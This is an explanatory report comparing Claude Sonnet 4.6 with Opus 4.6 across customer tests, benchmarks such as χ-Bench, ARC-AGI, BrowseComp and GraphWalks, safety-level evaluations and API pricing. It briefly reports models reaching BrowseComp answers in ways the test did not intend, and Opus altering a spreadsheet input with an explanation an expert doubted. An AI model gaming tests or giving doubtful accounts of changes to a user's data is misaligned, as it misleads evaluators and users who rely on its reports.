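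This is the only customer office test that compares Sonnet 4.6 directly with Opus 4.6. The statement gives no score for either model, so "matches" might mean a tie or a gap of a few points that the speaker thought unimportant. It also doesn't give the number of questions or the effort settings.

Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, ran its own test of difficult questions about business files. Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 15 percentage points, a large improvement that is consistent with the gap between the two models on GDPval-AA. But Box didn't give Sonnet 4.5's score in the announcement, and a rise from 40% to 55% would mean something quite different from a rise from 80% to 95% to someone deciding whether to rely on the answers. Box also didn't give a score for any Opus model, so the result doesn't directly show whether Sonnet could replace one.

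Another customer reported that Sonnet 4.6 scored 94% on its insurance benchmark, the highest of any model it had tested for operating a computer. The customer said that work such as taking in insurance applications and recording first reports of losses needs this accuracy. The announcement doesn't say how many tasks the benchmark has, how the customer scored them or whether it had tested Opus 4.6. The result does fit OSWorld-Verified, where the two 4.6 models were level.

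Similar reports cover retrieving answers for financial firms, routing contracts and preparing for trials, in even less detail. Anthropic chose which statements to print, and was unlikely to include a customer who found Sonnet 4.6 clearly worse than Opus 4.6. The statements so add little to the evidence on how close the two models were, and are useful mainly because they name kinds of work that the public tests barely cover.

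### Healthcare paperwork

The best later comparison is *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026; also written CHI-Bench), by researchers outside Anthropic. It tested agents on the administration of American health insurance, giving them a simulator of 20 healthcare applications with 50 simulated patients, and a handbook of 1,290 documents covering procedures, software and medical policy. For each case, the agent had to find the rules that applied, then use the simulator's tools to work through the case and complete it correctly.

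The 75 tasks fall into three equal groups. In prior authorization, the agent works for a doctor's office and asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilization management, it works for the insurer and reviews such a request, passing it from nurse to physician. In care management, it acts as a nurse who contacts a patient, carries out assessments and writes a care plan. The agent can't change a step after submitting it or passing it on.

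An attempt succeeds only if the final records pass fixed checks and an AI judge approves the work. Chen and colleagues ran each task three times, and ran both Claude models in Claude Code. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Result on χ-Bench | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 225 | 59 (26.2%) | 63 (28.0%) |
| Prior authorization | 24.0% | 18.7% |
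| Utilization management | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| Care management | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of 75 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks solved all three times, out of 75 | 9 | 14 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate of the 30 pairings of model and harness in the study, and Sonnet 4.6 came second. Sonnet also finished ahead of the newer Opus 4.7, which succeeded on 24.4% of attempts. The two 4.6 models were four attempts apart, which is well within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 19.6% to 36.9%.

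The last two rows of the table show that Sonnet 4.6 solved slightly more of the tasks at least once, but Opus 4.6 was more consistent. In utilization management, Opus solved ten of the 25 tasks every time, while Sonnet solved only four every time. In care management, Sonnet solved 11 tasks at least once but none of them three times in a row.

Consistency matters in office work because nobody knows in advance which of three attempts will be the good one. Sonnet's pattern might suit a company that can easily check every result and rerun failed tasks, but a company that sends results out unchecked would do better with Opus's. Still, a difference of five tasks out of 75 is small, and the confidence intervals for solving a task three times running overlap heavily. The difference is more a reason for customers to test the models several times on the same work than proof that Opus 4.6 was more consistent.

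Changing the judge also affected the success rate more than switching between Sonnet and Opus did. When Chen and colleagues replaced the original judge, a Claude model, with GLM-5.2, a model from another company, Opus 4.6's success rate on the same attempts fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. They rejudged only three configurations, and Sonnet 4.6 wasn't one of them, so it's unclear whether the two models' scores would have stayed as close.

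### Building spreadsheets

People probably wonder whether they need Opus most often when the office work involves spreadsheets. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, tried the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines inside Excel in spring 2026. Their study is of limited use for comparing the two 4.6 models because the only Opus version they name is 4.7. They give no version number for Sonnet, though it was probably 4.6, the newest at the time.

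Grossman and Hsu, who teach business analytics, gave Claude five problems like those they set their students. The problems range from a 130-word brief about bidding to build a wall to a 1,420-word case about a power company, with 87 numbers in its exhibits. They already had correct spreadsheets for all five, so they could change the inputs and check whether Claude's spreadsheets still gave the right answers.

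Haiku sometimes made glaring errors, while Sonnet and Opus built correct models. Opus's spreadsheets were the most sophisticated. In optimization problems, for example, Opus added cells showing whether the solution satisfied each constraint, a technique that only some business schools teach. Grossman and Hsu agreed with the usual advice to start with Sonnet and move up to Opus for intricate, multi-step analysis.

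The only spreadsheet error they report from either Sonnet or Opus was made by Opus. In the power-company case, it changed a number in the data, which altered the final answer only in the sixth significant digit. Opus explained the change as a way to make the calculation more stable, but Grossman, an expert in optimization, didn't believe it. Evidently, the data still needed checking even with the more expensive model.

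These were textbook problems, and Claude may have seen some of them in training. The wall problem is a standard classroom exercise that the researchers and their students had given to AI models dozens of times. But Claude also did well on another exercise that the researchers had never given to students. The results suggest that for a self-contained spreadsheet with a clear brief, a user could get correct work without paying for Opus. Real-World Finance used harder spreadsheets, so it is better evidence of where Opus 4.6 might have been worth paying for.

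### How much could it finish alone?

None of these comparisons shows how good the work was in absolute terms. Artificial Analysis has since adopted harder tests of office work and run Sonnet 4.6 on them, which gives a partial answer. Its page for Opus 4.6 lists no scores on those tests, so they can't show how close the two models were.

Artificial Analysis now gives Sonnet 4.6 a GDPval-AA rating of 1243, but the drop doesn't mean the model got worse, because the test has changed. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to a second version with a new scale, several AI judges instead of one, and up to 250 turns per task. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a further revision, version 2.1, which fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The judges are now models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

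On this scale, Sonnet 4.6 is 357 points behind the DeepSeek model, the same gap as between it and Sonnet 4.5 in February. It would be expected to win about 11% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model and about 3% with Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at 1866. Work that was the best available in February now compares poorly with the competition, although it may be just as useful to the person who asked for it.

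A newer test, AA-Briefcase, sets tasks within business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, interview transcripts and spreadsheets. Sonnet 4.6 is rated 1062, a little above GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating is set at 1000. Like GDPval-AA, the test mainly measures how a model compares with others. The scores in the next table are easier to interpret on their own.

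| Test | The work | What earns credit | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents-AA | 452 long tasks from professional services | Files that meet the grading criteria | 28.0% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated business applications | Share of objectives met, or zero if the agent breaks a safeguard | 20.1% |
| AA-AnalystAgent | 80 calculations from spreadsheets and documents | The right answer in all five attempts | 20.0% |
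| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | Every criterion met | 15.8% |
| MLCR-AA | 60 questions about long medical records | A complete answer that contradicts nothing in the record | 7.8% |

These scores are far below the 94% that one customer reported for its insurance benchmark, even though MLCR-AA also tests the kind of reading that insurance claims staff do when they review a case. A model can apparently be good at entering claims correctly but poor at making sense of a claimant's medical history.

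GDP.pdf tasks have almost 13 criteria on average, and a model that misses one fails the whole task. A model that met each criterion 87% of the time, with its misses scattered at random, would score about 16%. Its answers would usually contain a mistake but be mostly right, so the scores don't mean that four-fifths of Sonnet 4.6's work was worthless.

AA-AnalystAgent is strict in another way, because a question counts only if the model gets it right five times out of five. Sonnet did that on 16 of the 80 questions. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be as low as 20%, if it always failed the other questions, or as high as about 72%, if every question were equally hard for it. AutomationBench-AA gives credit for part of a task, but Sonnet still scored only 20.1%. Its score may be low partly because it loses all credit for a task when it breaks a safeguard.

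A model from February 2026 will also tend to look weak on the tests in use in December, because Artificial Analysis drops tests once the best models have mastered them. A model can score low on hard tests and still do well on routine work, such as the spreadsheet problems that Grossman and Hsu set.

These results also don't refute Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.6 could do office work that had required Opus. On χ-Bench, Opus 4.6 failed in 72% of its attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 74%. Chen and colleagues have no full human baseline, so it isn't known how often a trained clerk would fail under the same rules. But neither model was close to good enough for a company that hoped to hand over such cases entirely.

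A company's other options depend on how easy the mistakes are to catch. Chen and colleagues categorized the 5,886 failed attempts across all the models in their study. In 23% of them, the agent never took a required final step, such as submitting the request, and an office could catch most of those with a checklist. In 35%, the agent made a wrong medical or procedural judgment, often despite having the relevant evidence. Such a case can look finished, and catching the error takes someone who could have done the work themselves.

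## Where did Opus 4.6 stay ahead, and how large was the gap overall?

Opus 4.6 kept a clear lead on abstract puzzles, very hard academic questions, recall of facts and online searches for obscure information. On most of these tests it scored about 7 to 11 points higher than Sonnet 4.6. Exceptions included a long-document test that Sonnet won by a wide margin. Two indexes that combine many tests put Opus ahead by only two or three points.

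| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), max effort | 58.3% | 68.8% | 10.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2, high effort | 60.4% | 69.2% | 8.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (easier puzzles), high effort | 86.5% | 94.0% | 7.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 86% | 94% | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 33.2% | 40.0% | 6.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.0% | 53.0% | 4.0 |
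| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.9% | 91.3% | 1.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 36% | 47% | 11 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 74.0% | 83.7% | 9.7 |

The mock AIME and SimpleQA Verified scores come from Epoch AI. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the ARC puzzles, and Anthropic ran the rest.

### Puzzles and mathematics

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows the model two or three pairs of grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of the test as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", roughly the ability to reason about something unfamiliar. ARC Prize used puzzles that it keeps private, so neither model is likely to have seen the answers.

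On ARC-AGI-2 at max effort, Sonnet 4.6 scored 10.5 points below Opus 4.6. It beat Opus 4.5 by almost 21 points, about two-thirds of the gap between the two Opus models, and beat Sonnet 4.5 by almost 45.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The public set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles. If the private set is about as large, and a quarter of its puzzles were solved by only one of the two models, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. Opus's lead is a little over two standard errors at max effort and a little under two at high effort. Opus also leads on ARC-AGI-1.

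The models scored slightly higher at high effort than at max, but the difference probably means little. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 used up the available thinking tokens at every effort level, so its scores were very similar. Sonnet's two scores differ by two or three puzzles out of 120.

When both models score well, a small gap in percentage points can mean a large difference in error rates. Opus led by 7.5 points on ARC-AGI-1, but Sonnet failed more than twice as many puzzles (13.5% against 6%). On Epoch's mock AIME, a practice version of an American high school mathematics competition, Sonnet missed 14% of the problems and Opus missed 6%. On the real 2025 competition, Anthropic reports scores of 95.6% for Sonnet and 99.8% for Opus, but it suspects that exposure to the problems in training inflated both.

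Results on Epoch's game-based tests were less consistent. Opus led by 25% to 16% on Mystery Game Puzzles, while Sonnet led by 23% to 21% on chess puzzles. Both were far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at chess, which solved 60% of the same puzzles.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in July, five months after Sonnet 4.6 came out.

### Academic questions and recall

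Humanity's Last Exam gives the strongest evidence that Opus 4.6 was better at hard academic questions. It has 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge, and Anthropic used it to promote Opus 4.6 at launch. Without tools, Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.6 by 6.8 points. This lead is about five standard errors, even on the cautious assumption that the two models answered separate sets of questions.

Anthropic also ran the exam with web search and code execution. When the model's context window was nearly full, it could summarize its earlier work, a technique called compaction, which let it continue for up to three million tokens. Anthropic blocked websites that were likely to contain the answers. It then had Sonnet 4.5 look for transcripts in which a model seemed to have found the answers anyway, and staff marked the confirmed cases as incorrect.

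Tools raised Sonnet's score by 15.8 points and Opus 4.6's by 13.0, which narrowed the gap to 4.0 points, still almost three standard errors. Sonnet beat Opus 4.5 by 2.4 points without tools and 5.6 with them.

SimpleQA Verified is a purer test of memory. Its questions are short and factual, and reasoning helps little if the model hasn't learned the answer. Opus 4.6 led by 11 points, one of its largest leads, but still missed more than half the questions.

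On two other tests of knowledge, Sonnet 4.6 made no progress over Sonnet 4.5, though it improved a lot almost everywhere else. One is a set of specialist virology questions with images, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Both Sonnet models scored 39.7%, which Anthropic describes as well below both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The other, MMMLU, covers 57 academic subjects in 14 languages other than English. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3%, slightly less than Sonnet 4.5 and 1.8 points less than Opus 4.6.

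Another exception is MILU, a test of ten Indian languages and English, on which the two 4.6 models tied at 89.6%. On a broader test of 42 languages, Opus led by 1.4 points overall and by 4.1 in Igbo, one of the languages in which both models scored lowest.

Opus 4.6 scored only slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. Anthropic reported a gap of 1.4 points, or about three questions. Epoch found a wider gap, with Opus at 91% and Sonnet at 87%, but even that is only about eight questions and could easily be due to chance.

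Physics research is harder to judge because only Opus's score is available. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Opus scored 13% on CritPt, a set of unpublished research-level physics problems. Without thinking, it scored about 3%. At its release, Opus led every other model on CritPt, GDPval-AA and the terminal test. Sonnet 4.6 then took first place on the last two but not on CritPt, so it presumably scored no more than 13% there.

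### Finding things on the web

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.01%, a gap of 123 questions, or about six standard errors. Both models ran without thinking because Anthropic found they did better that way.

Anthropic has corrected both figures, which it originally published as 83.97% for Opus and 74.72% for Sonnet. On 6 March 2026, it announced that an improved detection system had found more answers reached in ways the test did not intend, nine from Sonnet and three from Opus. Anthropic marked these answers wrong, which widened the gap from 9.25 points to 9.72.

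The correction may lower the scores slightly too much, because Anthropic did not let either model retry those questions. In a separate version of the test, where a coordinating agent divides the work among other agents, Anthropic flagged 11 answers from each model and reran those questions with the leaks removed. Sonnet still got five right and Opus eight. Even if Sonnet had regained all nine answers it lost in the main version, it would still have been about nine points behind Opus.

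Using several agents helped Sonnet much more than Opus. With several agents, Sonnet scored 82.07% and Opus 86.57%, a gap of 4.5 points, which is less than half the gap between single agents. Multi-agent Sonnet also came within two points of a single Opus agent, though this comparison ignores the cost of the extra agents.

Sonnet also did better when it could search for longer. Its score was 64.69% with a limit of one million tokens, 69.67% with three million and 74.01% with ten million. If the trend continued, Sonnet would need a limit of roughly 100 million tokens to match Opus's score at ten million, but the trend might well flatten before then.

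DeepSearchQA's 900 research prompts ask for complete lists of answers, so the model has to keep searching after it finds the first few. The score penalizes both missing and wrong items. Opus scored 91.3% and Sonnet 89.2%. Anthropic's system card called Sonnet's result state of the art, which was true only with Opus excluded.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic's life-science tests include some of Opus's largest leads and one of the closest results. In these tests, the models had a command line and could install software, but ran without extended thinking.

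| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPipelineBench (running standard analyses) | 52.1% | 53.1% | 28.5% | 19.3% |
| BioMysteryBench (solving problems from raw data) | 50.4% | 61.5% | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Phylogenetics (evolutionary trees) | 49.1% | 61.3% | 42.1% | 33.8% |
| Organic chemistry | 48.4% | 53.9% | 48.6% | 31.2% |
| Structural biology, multiple choice | 85.3% | 88.3% | 81.7% | 70.9% |
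| Structural biology, open-ended | 24.7% | 28.4% | 21.2% | 17.9% |

The first two rows both involve computational work on biological data. In BioPipelineBench, a model carries out established kinds of analysis, such as assembling the genomes in a mixed sample, and Sonnet was one point behind Opus. In BioMysteryBench, the model gets unprocessed data and a question, such as which gene someone has disabled or which virus has infected a sample. It has to decide what to look for as well as how to analyze the data, and Sonnet was 11.1 points behind.

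The phylogenetics test includes both calculations about evolutionary trees and reading tree diagrams. Anthropic gives only a combined score, so it isn't clear which part accounts for Opus's 12.2-point lead.

Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Opus 4.5 on every test in the table except organic chemistry, where it trailed by 0.2 points. A biologist satisfied with Opus 4.5 could probably have switched to Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.6 would have performed considerably better. Anthropic has not released the tests or said how many questions they contain, so we can't calculate how much of each gap could be due to luck. But Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.6 on all six tests, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

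### Long documents, charts and medical calculations

Anthropic used two tests with very long inputs, and they gave opposite results. The first, MRCR, measures retrieval. The model reads a long conversation containing eight near-identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and must reproduce the response to one of them, such as the fourth. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the original response.

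The second test, GraphWalks, fills the input with a network of points connected by one-way links. In one kind of problem, the model must list every point exactly a given number of steps from a starting point. In the other, it must find a point's "parents", meaning all the points that link to it. The score again accounts for both missing and wrong answers. The figures below are for max effort.

| Test | Length (tokens) | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
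|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 128,000–256,000 | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| MRCR | 524,000–1,024,000 | 65.8 | 76.0 |
| GraphWalks, counting steps | 256,000 | 74.5 | 61.1 |
| GraphWalks, counting steps | 1,024,000 | 73.8 | 38.7 |
| GraphWalks, finding parents | 256,000 | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| GraphWalks, finding parents | 1,024,000 | 86.4 | 72.0 |

Sonnet's 35-point lead at counting steps in the longest inputs is much larger than any lead Opus had on the tests in this section. Opus's score fell by more than 22 points between the shorter and longer inputs, while Sonnet's barely changed. Each version of the test has 100 problems, so chance can't explain a difference of that size. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its best model for this kind of problem when it was released, and said the same of Sonnet 4.6 twelve days later.

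Customers could not reproduce all of this comparison, though, because Anthropic used an internal setting to run some of the longest inputs, which exceeded both models' public limit of one million tokens.

This matters most for MRCR. On the 29 problems that did fit, Sonnet scored 77.8 at max effort. Anthropic gives no exact figure for Opus on those problems, but says its score was within a point of the 76.0 it got on the full test. With a fixed allowance of 64,000 thinking tokens, Sonnet scored 71.3 on 54 problems, against roughly 78 for Opus. Opus was therefore better at retrieval across the full test, but there is too little evidence to say customers would have noticed.

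Some outside evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 was not uniformly strong on long inputs. Artificial Analysis found that it scored three points lower than Opus 4.5 on a separate test of reasoning over long documents.

Sonnet also kept up with Opus on charts and scientific figures. On CharXiv, which asks questions about charts from scientific papers, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Opus 68.7%. With an image-cropping tool, both scored 77.4%. On a test of figures from biology papers, Sonnet led by 0.8 points without the tool and trailed by 1.2 with it.

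On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, Opus led by half a point without tools, 75.0% to 74.5%, and by one point with a cropping tool. The system card's main table shows Sonnet ahead without tools, 74.5% to 73.9%, because it uses Opus's score from before Anthropic changed the prompt and the grading method.

In MedCalc-Bench, the model reads a patient's notes and applies one of 55 medical calculators, writing code to do the arithmetic. Sonnet scored 86.24% and Opus 85.24%. The scores are too close to show that Sonnet was better, but they suggest there was little reason to pay for Opus for this kind of calculation.

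### Is there a pattern?

Opus's lead may have been widest where a task required stored knowledge or new abstractions, and narrowest where a model could use tools and work in many steps. This is an inference from the scores that Anthropic has not tested. It is plausible because a larger model can generally store more facts, and a smaller one can partly compensate by looking things up and checking its work.

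Several results fit the idea that Opus's lead shrinks when the models can use tools. Opus was far ahead on SimpleQA Verified and ARC-AGI-2, while the two models were level at operating a computer. Humanity's Last Exam offers the fairest check because it compares the models on the same questions with and without tools, and the gap was smaller with tools.

But on all three image tests, the cropping tool helped Opus more than Sonnet, so tools don't always narrow the gap. Unlike a search engine, which supplies facts a model hasn't memorized, a cropping tool only gives the model a closer look at an image it already has.

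BrowseComp is a more serious problem for the explanation, because it involves tools and many steps, yet Opus led by almost ten points. Opus also led by 11.1 points on BioMysteryBench and by seven on OpenRCA, the test of tracing software failures, and both gave the models tools and a lot of work. Conversely, Sonnet won on GraphWalks without tools and tied on MILU, which depends heavily on stored knowledge.

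A better explanation may be that Sonnet kept up when the task made the method clear, and fell behind when it had to find the method or recall the facts itself. That would explain the contrast between BioPipelineBench and BioMysteryBench. It would also explain the results on GraphWalks, which is laborious but gives exact instructions, and on MedCalc-Bench, which specifies the calculator. BrowseComp and OpenRCA require a model to decide where to look next, and the ARC puzzles consist almost entirely of finding the rule.

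This version fits more of the results, but that is expected because it was written with the results already known. It still doesn't explain the tie on MILU. The GPQA Diamond result is less of a problem, because both models scored around 90%, which left little room for a gap. A proper test would use new tasks, describe the method for half of them, and check whether Sonnet fell further behind on the other half.

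### The combined indexes

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines ten tests of agentic work, coding, scientific reasoning and other skills. Opus 4.6 scored 53, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.2. Both Claude models ran at max effort, where Sonnet used more tokens than Opus.

Sonnet 4.5 had scored 43, seven points behind Opus 4.5, which implies that Opus 4.5 scored 50. From version 4.5 to 4.6, Sonnet gained eight points and Opus gained three, so the gap shrank to two points. Sonnet 4.6 also scored one point higher than Opus 4.5, which supports Willison's modest reading of Anthropic's claim.

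A two-point gap on an index can hide much larger gaps on particular tests. In a simple average of ten tests, for example, Opus could have led by ten points on two and tied on the rest. The index also includes GDPval-AA and the terminal test, both of which Sonnet won. Someone whose work resembled BrowseComp or Humanity's Last Exam would have seen a bigger difference than the index shows, while someone who mainly wanted spreadsheets and slides might have seen none.

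The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on a common scale that does not run from 0 to 100. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.6 at 156 and Sonnet 4.6 at 153. Its index is slightly less favorable to both Claude models than Artificial Analysis's, since it places GPT-5.2 ahead of them at 157. At its release, Sonnet ranked fourth among the 160 models Epoch tracked.

The three-point gap may be slightly too large if the index includes Epoch's Terminal-Bench scores, because those scores depend heavily on the harnesses other teams had built around Opus.

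Epoch now ranks Opus 4.6 38th and Sonnet 4.6 55th of 242 models, and the highest score on its index is 173.

### What the safety assessment adds

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it could help someone build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. It then assigns a safety level, which determines the safeguards the model must have. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 performed "at or below the level of Claude Opus 4.6" on its automated evaluations. Both models received AI Safety Level 3.

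The shared level is weak evidence that the models were close. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also have it, so it covers models that differ a great deal. The scores behind the decision are more informative, and they are mostly consistent with the rest of the evidence.

Opus was only slightly ahead in cybersecurity. It reproduced 66.6% of the known flaws in CyberGym, while Sonnet reproduced 65.2%. On Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, Opus had a success rate of 93% and Sonnet 90%. Opus had clearer leads on the virology questions and on some of the AI research tasks, such as training a simulated four-legged robot to move.

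Later in the same document, Anthropic says that Sonnet's scores were lower than or equal to Opus's on "the majority" of the evaluations, which is more accurate than "at or below." Sonnet scored 0.84 to Opus's 0.79 on one of two long virology tasks, and was slightly ahead at speeding up low-level code. It also did slightly better on 45 of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, solving an average of 21.7. The differences are small, and Anthropic reported the best score from several versions of Sonnet saved during training, so the scores may not describe the model that customers received.

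## What did users pay for Sonnet 4.6, and how much less was that than Opus?

Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 40% less than Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25. Anthropic had cut the Opus price by two-thirds in November 2025, so the five-fold price gap given in some reports was out of date by February 2026. People on Claude's free and subscription plans got Sonnet 4.6 at no extra charge.

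### How the gap shrank

In October 2025, Anthropic charged $15/$75 for Opus 4.1, then its newest Opus model, which was five times the $3/$15 it charged for Sonnet 4.5. The gap was the same for older models on the price list. Opus 3 and Opus 4 cost $15/$75, and every Sonnet back to 3.5 cost $3/$15.

Opus 4.5 ended that pattern on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released it at $5/$25. Opus 4.6 kept the new price.

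| Date | Newest Sonnet | Newest Opus | Sonnet's discount per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, $3/$15 | Opus 4.1, $15/$75 | 80% |
| 24 November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, $3/$15 | Opus 4.5, $5/$25 | 40% |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, $3/$15 | Opus 4.6, $5/$25 | 40% |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5, $2/$10 | Opus 4.8, $5/$25 | 60% |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5, $2/$10 | Opus 5.5, $4/$20 | 50% |

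A job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost $60 on Sonnet 4.6, with $30 for input (10 × $3) and $30 for output (2 × $15). The same job would cost $100 on Opus 4.6, with $50 each for input and output. At the old Opus price, it would have cost $300. Choosing Sonnet therefore saved $40 in February 2026, compared with $240 the previous October.

Sonnet's input and output prices were both 40% lower than Opus's, so users saved 40% with any mix of input and output if both models used the same number of tokens. The models often used different numbers of tokens.

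The day after Sonnet 4.6 came out, Artificial Analysis cited the November cut in Opus's price and concluded that the range of uses where Sonnet made sense over Opus was "narrower than ever". The smaller price gap did weaken the case for Sonnet, but Sonnet had also come closer to Opus in ability, which gave customers a new reason to choose it.

### The one-fifth error

VentureBeat's report on the release is the most prominent source of the mistake. It called Sonnet 4.6 a "seismic repricing event" and listed Anthropic's flagship Opus models at $15/$75, or five times the Sonnet price. A copy of the article saved on 30 March 2026, almost six weeks later, still had the old figure and no correction.

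The article reported Opus 4.6's benchmark scores correctly but paired them with the price of an older Opus. On the 10-million-token job above, a reader who trusted the article's price ratio would have expected Opus to cost $300 instead of $100, and would have overestimated the saving from using Sonnet sixfold.

VentureBeat also suggested that agents too expensive to run continuously in January had become affordable in February, although Anthropic's prices for its newest models were the same in both months. In February, customers could get a better model for the same $3/$15.

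The mistake is understandable because Anthropic gave no Opus price in its announcement of Sonnet 4.6, so reporters had to find one elsewhere. Sonnet 4.6 did cost one-fifth as much as Opus 4.1, which was still on sale at $15/$75, but the comparison was with Opus 4.6.

The one-fifth figure remained in use well after launch week. McNeece (2026), who runs the British company 365i, put "a Fifth of the Price" in the headline of *Anthropic Releases Claude Sonnet 4.6*, and kept the figure when updating the article on 22 April to cover Opus 4.7.

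### What changed a real bill

Few large customers would have paid the full $60 for that job. Anthropic offers discounts for repeated input and for work that can wait, and negotiates others with its biggest customers.

The discount for repeated input, called prompt caching, matters most for agents. An agent's harness typically sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so the customer pays for the same text many times. With caching, Anthropic stores the text after the first request and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, twice the normal price to store it for an hour, and a tenth of the normal price for each later read. A five-minute cache saves money after one reuse, because 1.25 + 0.1 is less than the 2 that the customer would otherwise pay, and an hour-long cache saves money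 after two.

An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step sends 3.45 million input tokens over 50 requests, but only 118,000 of them are new. Without caching, the input costs $10.35 on Sonnet 4.6 and $17.25 on Opus 4.6. With caching, it costs about $1.44 on Sonnet and $2.40 on Opus, provided the agent never pauses long enough for the stored text to expire. Input on Opus with caching therefore costs less than a quarter as much as input on Sonnet without it.

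Anthropic also takes 50% off input and output prices for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests together and collect the answers later. This suits work that can wait, such as sorting an archive of documents. Customers can combine the batch discount with caching. Anthropic charges 10% more for customers who need their requests processed in the United States.

The next table applies these rules to the same job of 10 million input and 2 million output tokens. The caching rows assume that the model reads 9 million of the input tokens from a five-minute cache and the other million are new.

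| Terms | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $60.00 | $100.00 |
| US-only processing | $66.00 | $110.00 |
| Caching | $36.45 | $60.75 |
| Batch processing | $30.00 | $50.00 |
| Caching and batch processing | $18.23 | $30.38 |
| Every request over 200,000 input tokens, at launch | $105.00 | $175.00 |

Sonnet cost 40% less than Opus in every row, because Anthropic applied the same multipliers to both models. Costs varied far more between rows than between the two models. The same job on Sonnet could cost $18 or $105, and Opus in a batch cost less than Sonnet at list price. Caching also raised output's share of Sonnet's bill from half at list price to 82%, so a model's tendency to write at length matters more to a customer who caches well.

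Some charges are the same for both models, which reduces the percentage saved. Web search costs $10 per 1,000 searches with either model. If the example job included 1,000 searches, it would cost $70 with Sonnet and $110 with Opus, making Sonnet 36% cheaper.

The price gap was wider for users who chose Opus 4.6's "fast mode". By June 2026, Anthropic offered it at $30/$150, ten times Sonnet's list price, and had no fast mode for Sonnet.

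### The surcharge on long requests

The last row of the table shows the higher rates that Anthropic charged on both models for requests with over 200,000 input tokens, which applied only for the first few weeks after launch. *How Much Does Claude Sonnet 4.6 Really Cost?* (Innocent, 2026) gives the higher rate for Sonnet as $6/$22.50, and Anthropic set the rate for Opus 4.6 at $10/$37.50. On both models, input cost twice as much as usual and output one and a half times as much.

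Under Anthropic's rules for Sonnet 4.5, which had the same long-request rates, the surcharge applied to the whole request, not just the part beyond the limit. Text read from a cache also counted toward the limit. If the same rules applied to Sonnet 4.6, the input for a 200,000-token request cost $0.60, and 1,000 more tokens raised that to about $1.21.

Anthropic dropped the surcharge for both models on 13 March 2026, 24 days after Sonnet 4.6 came out. The company said in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that a 900,000-token request would cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one. The input for a 900,000-token request fell from $5.40 to $2.70 on Sonnet and from $9.00 to $4.50 on Opus, so very long documents now cost less on Opus than they had on Sonnet the day before.

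The change surprised Willison because Anthropic's main rivals still charged extra for long prompts. Google's higher rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro began at 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI's higher rate for GPT-5.4 began at 272,000.

### Subscribers and free users

Most people who use Claude through its app don't pay by the token. When Anthropic brought Sonnet 4.6 to the free plan, it also let free users create files with Claude, connect it to outside services, use skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and continue long conversations through automatic summaries.

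Axios' *Anthropic's newest AI model is cheaper and faster* (2026) describes this as a familiar pattern. An AI company launches a premium model and later brings much of its ability to free users. The headline's "cheaper" is accurate only in comparison with Opus, because Sonnet's price had not changed.

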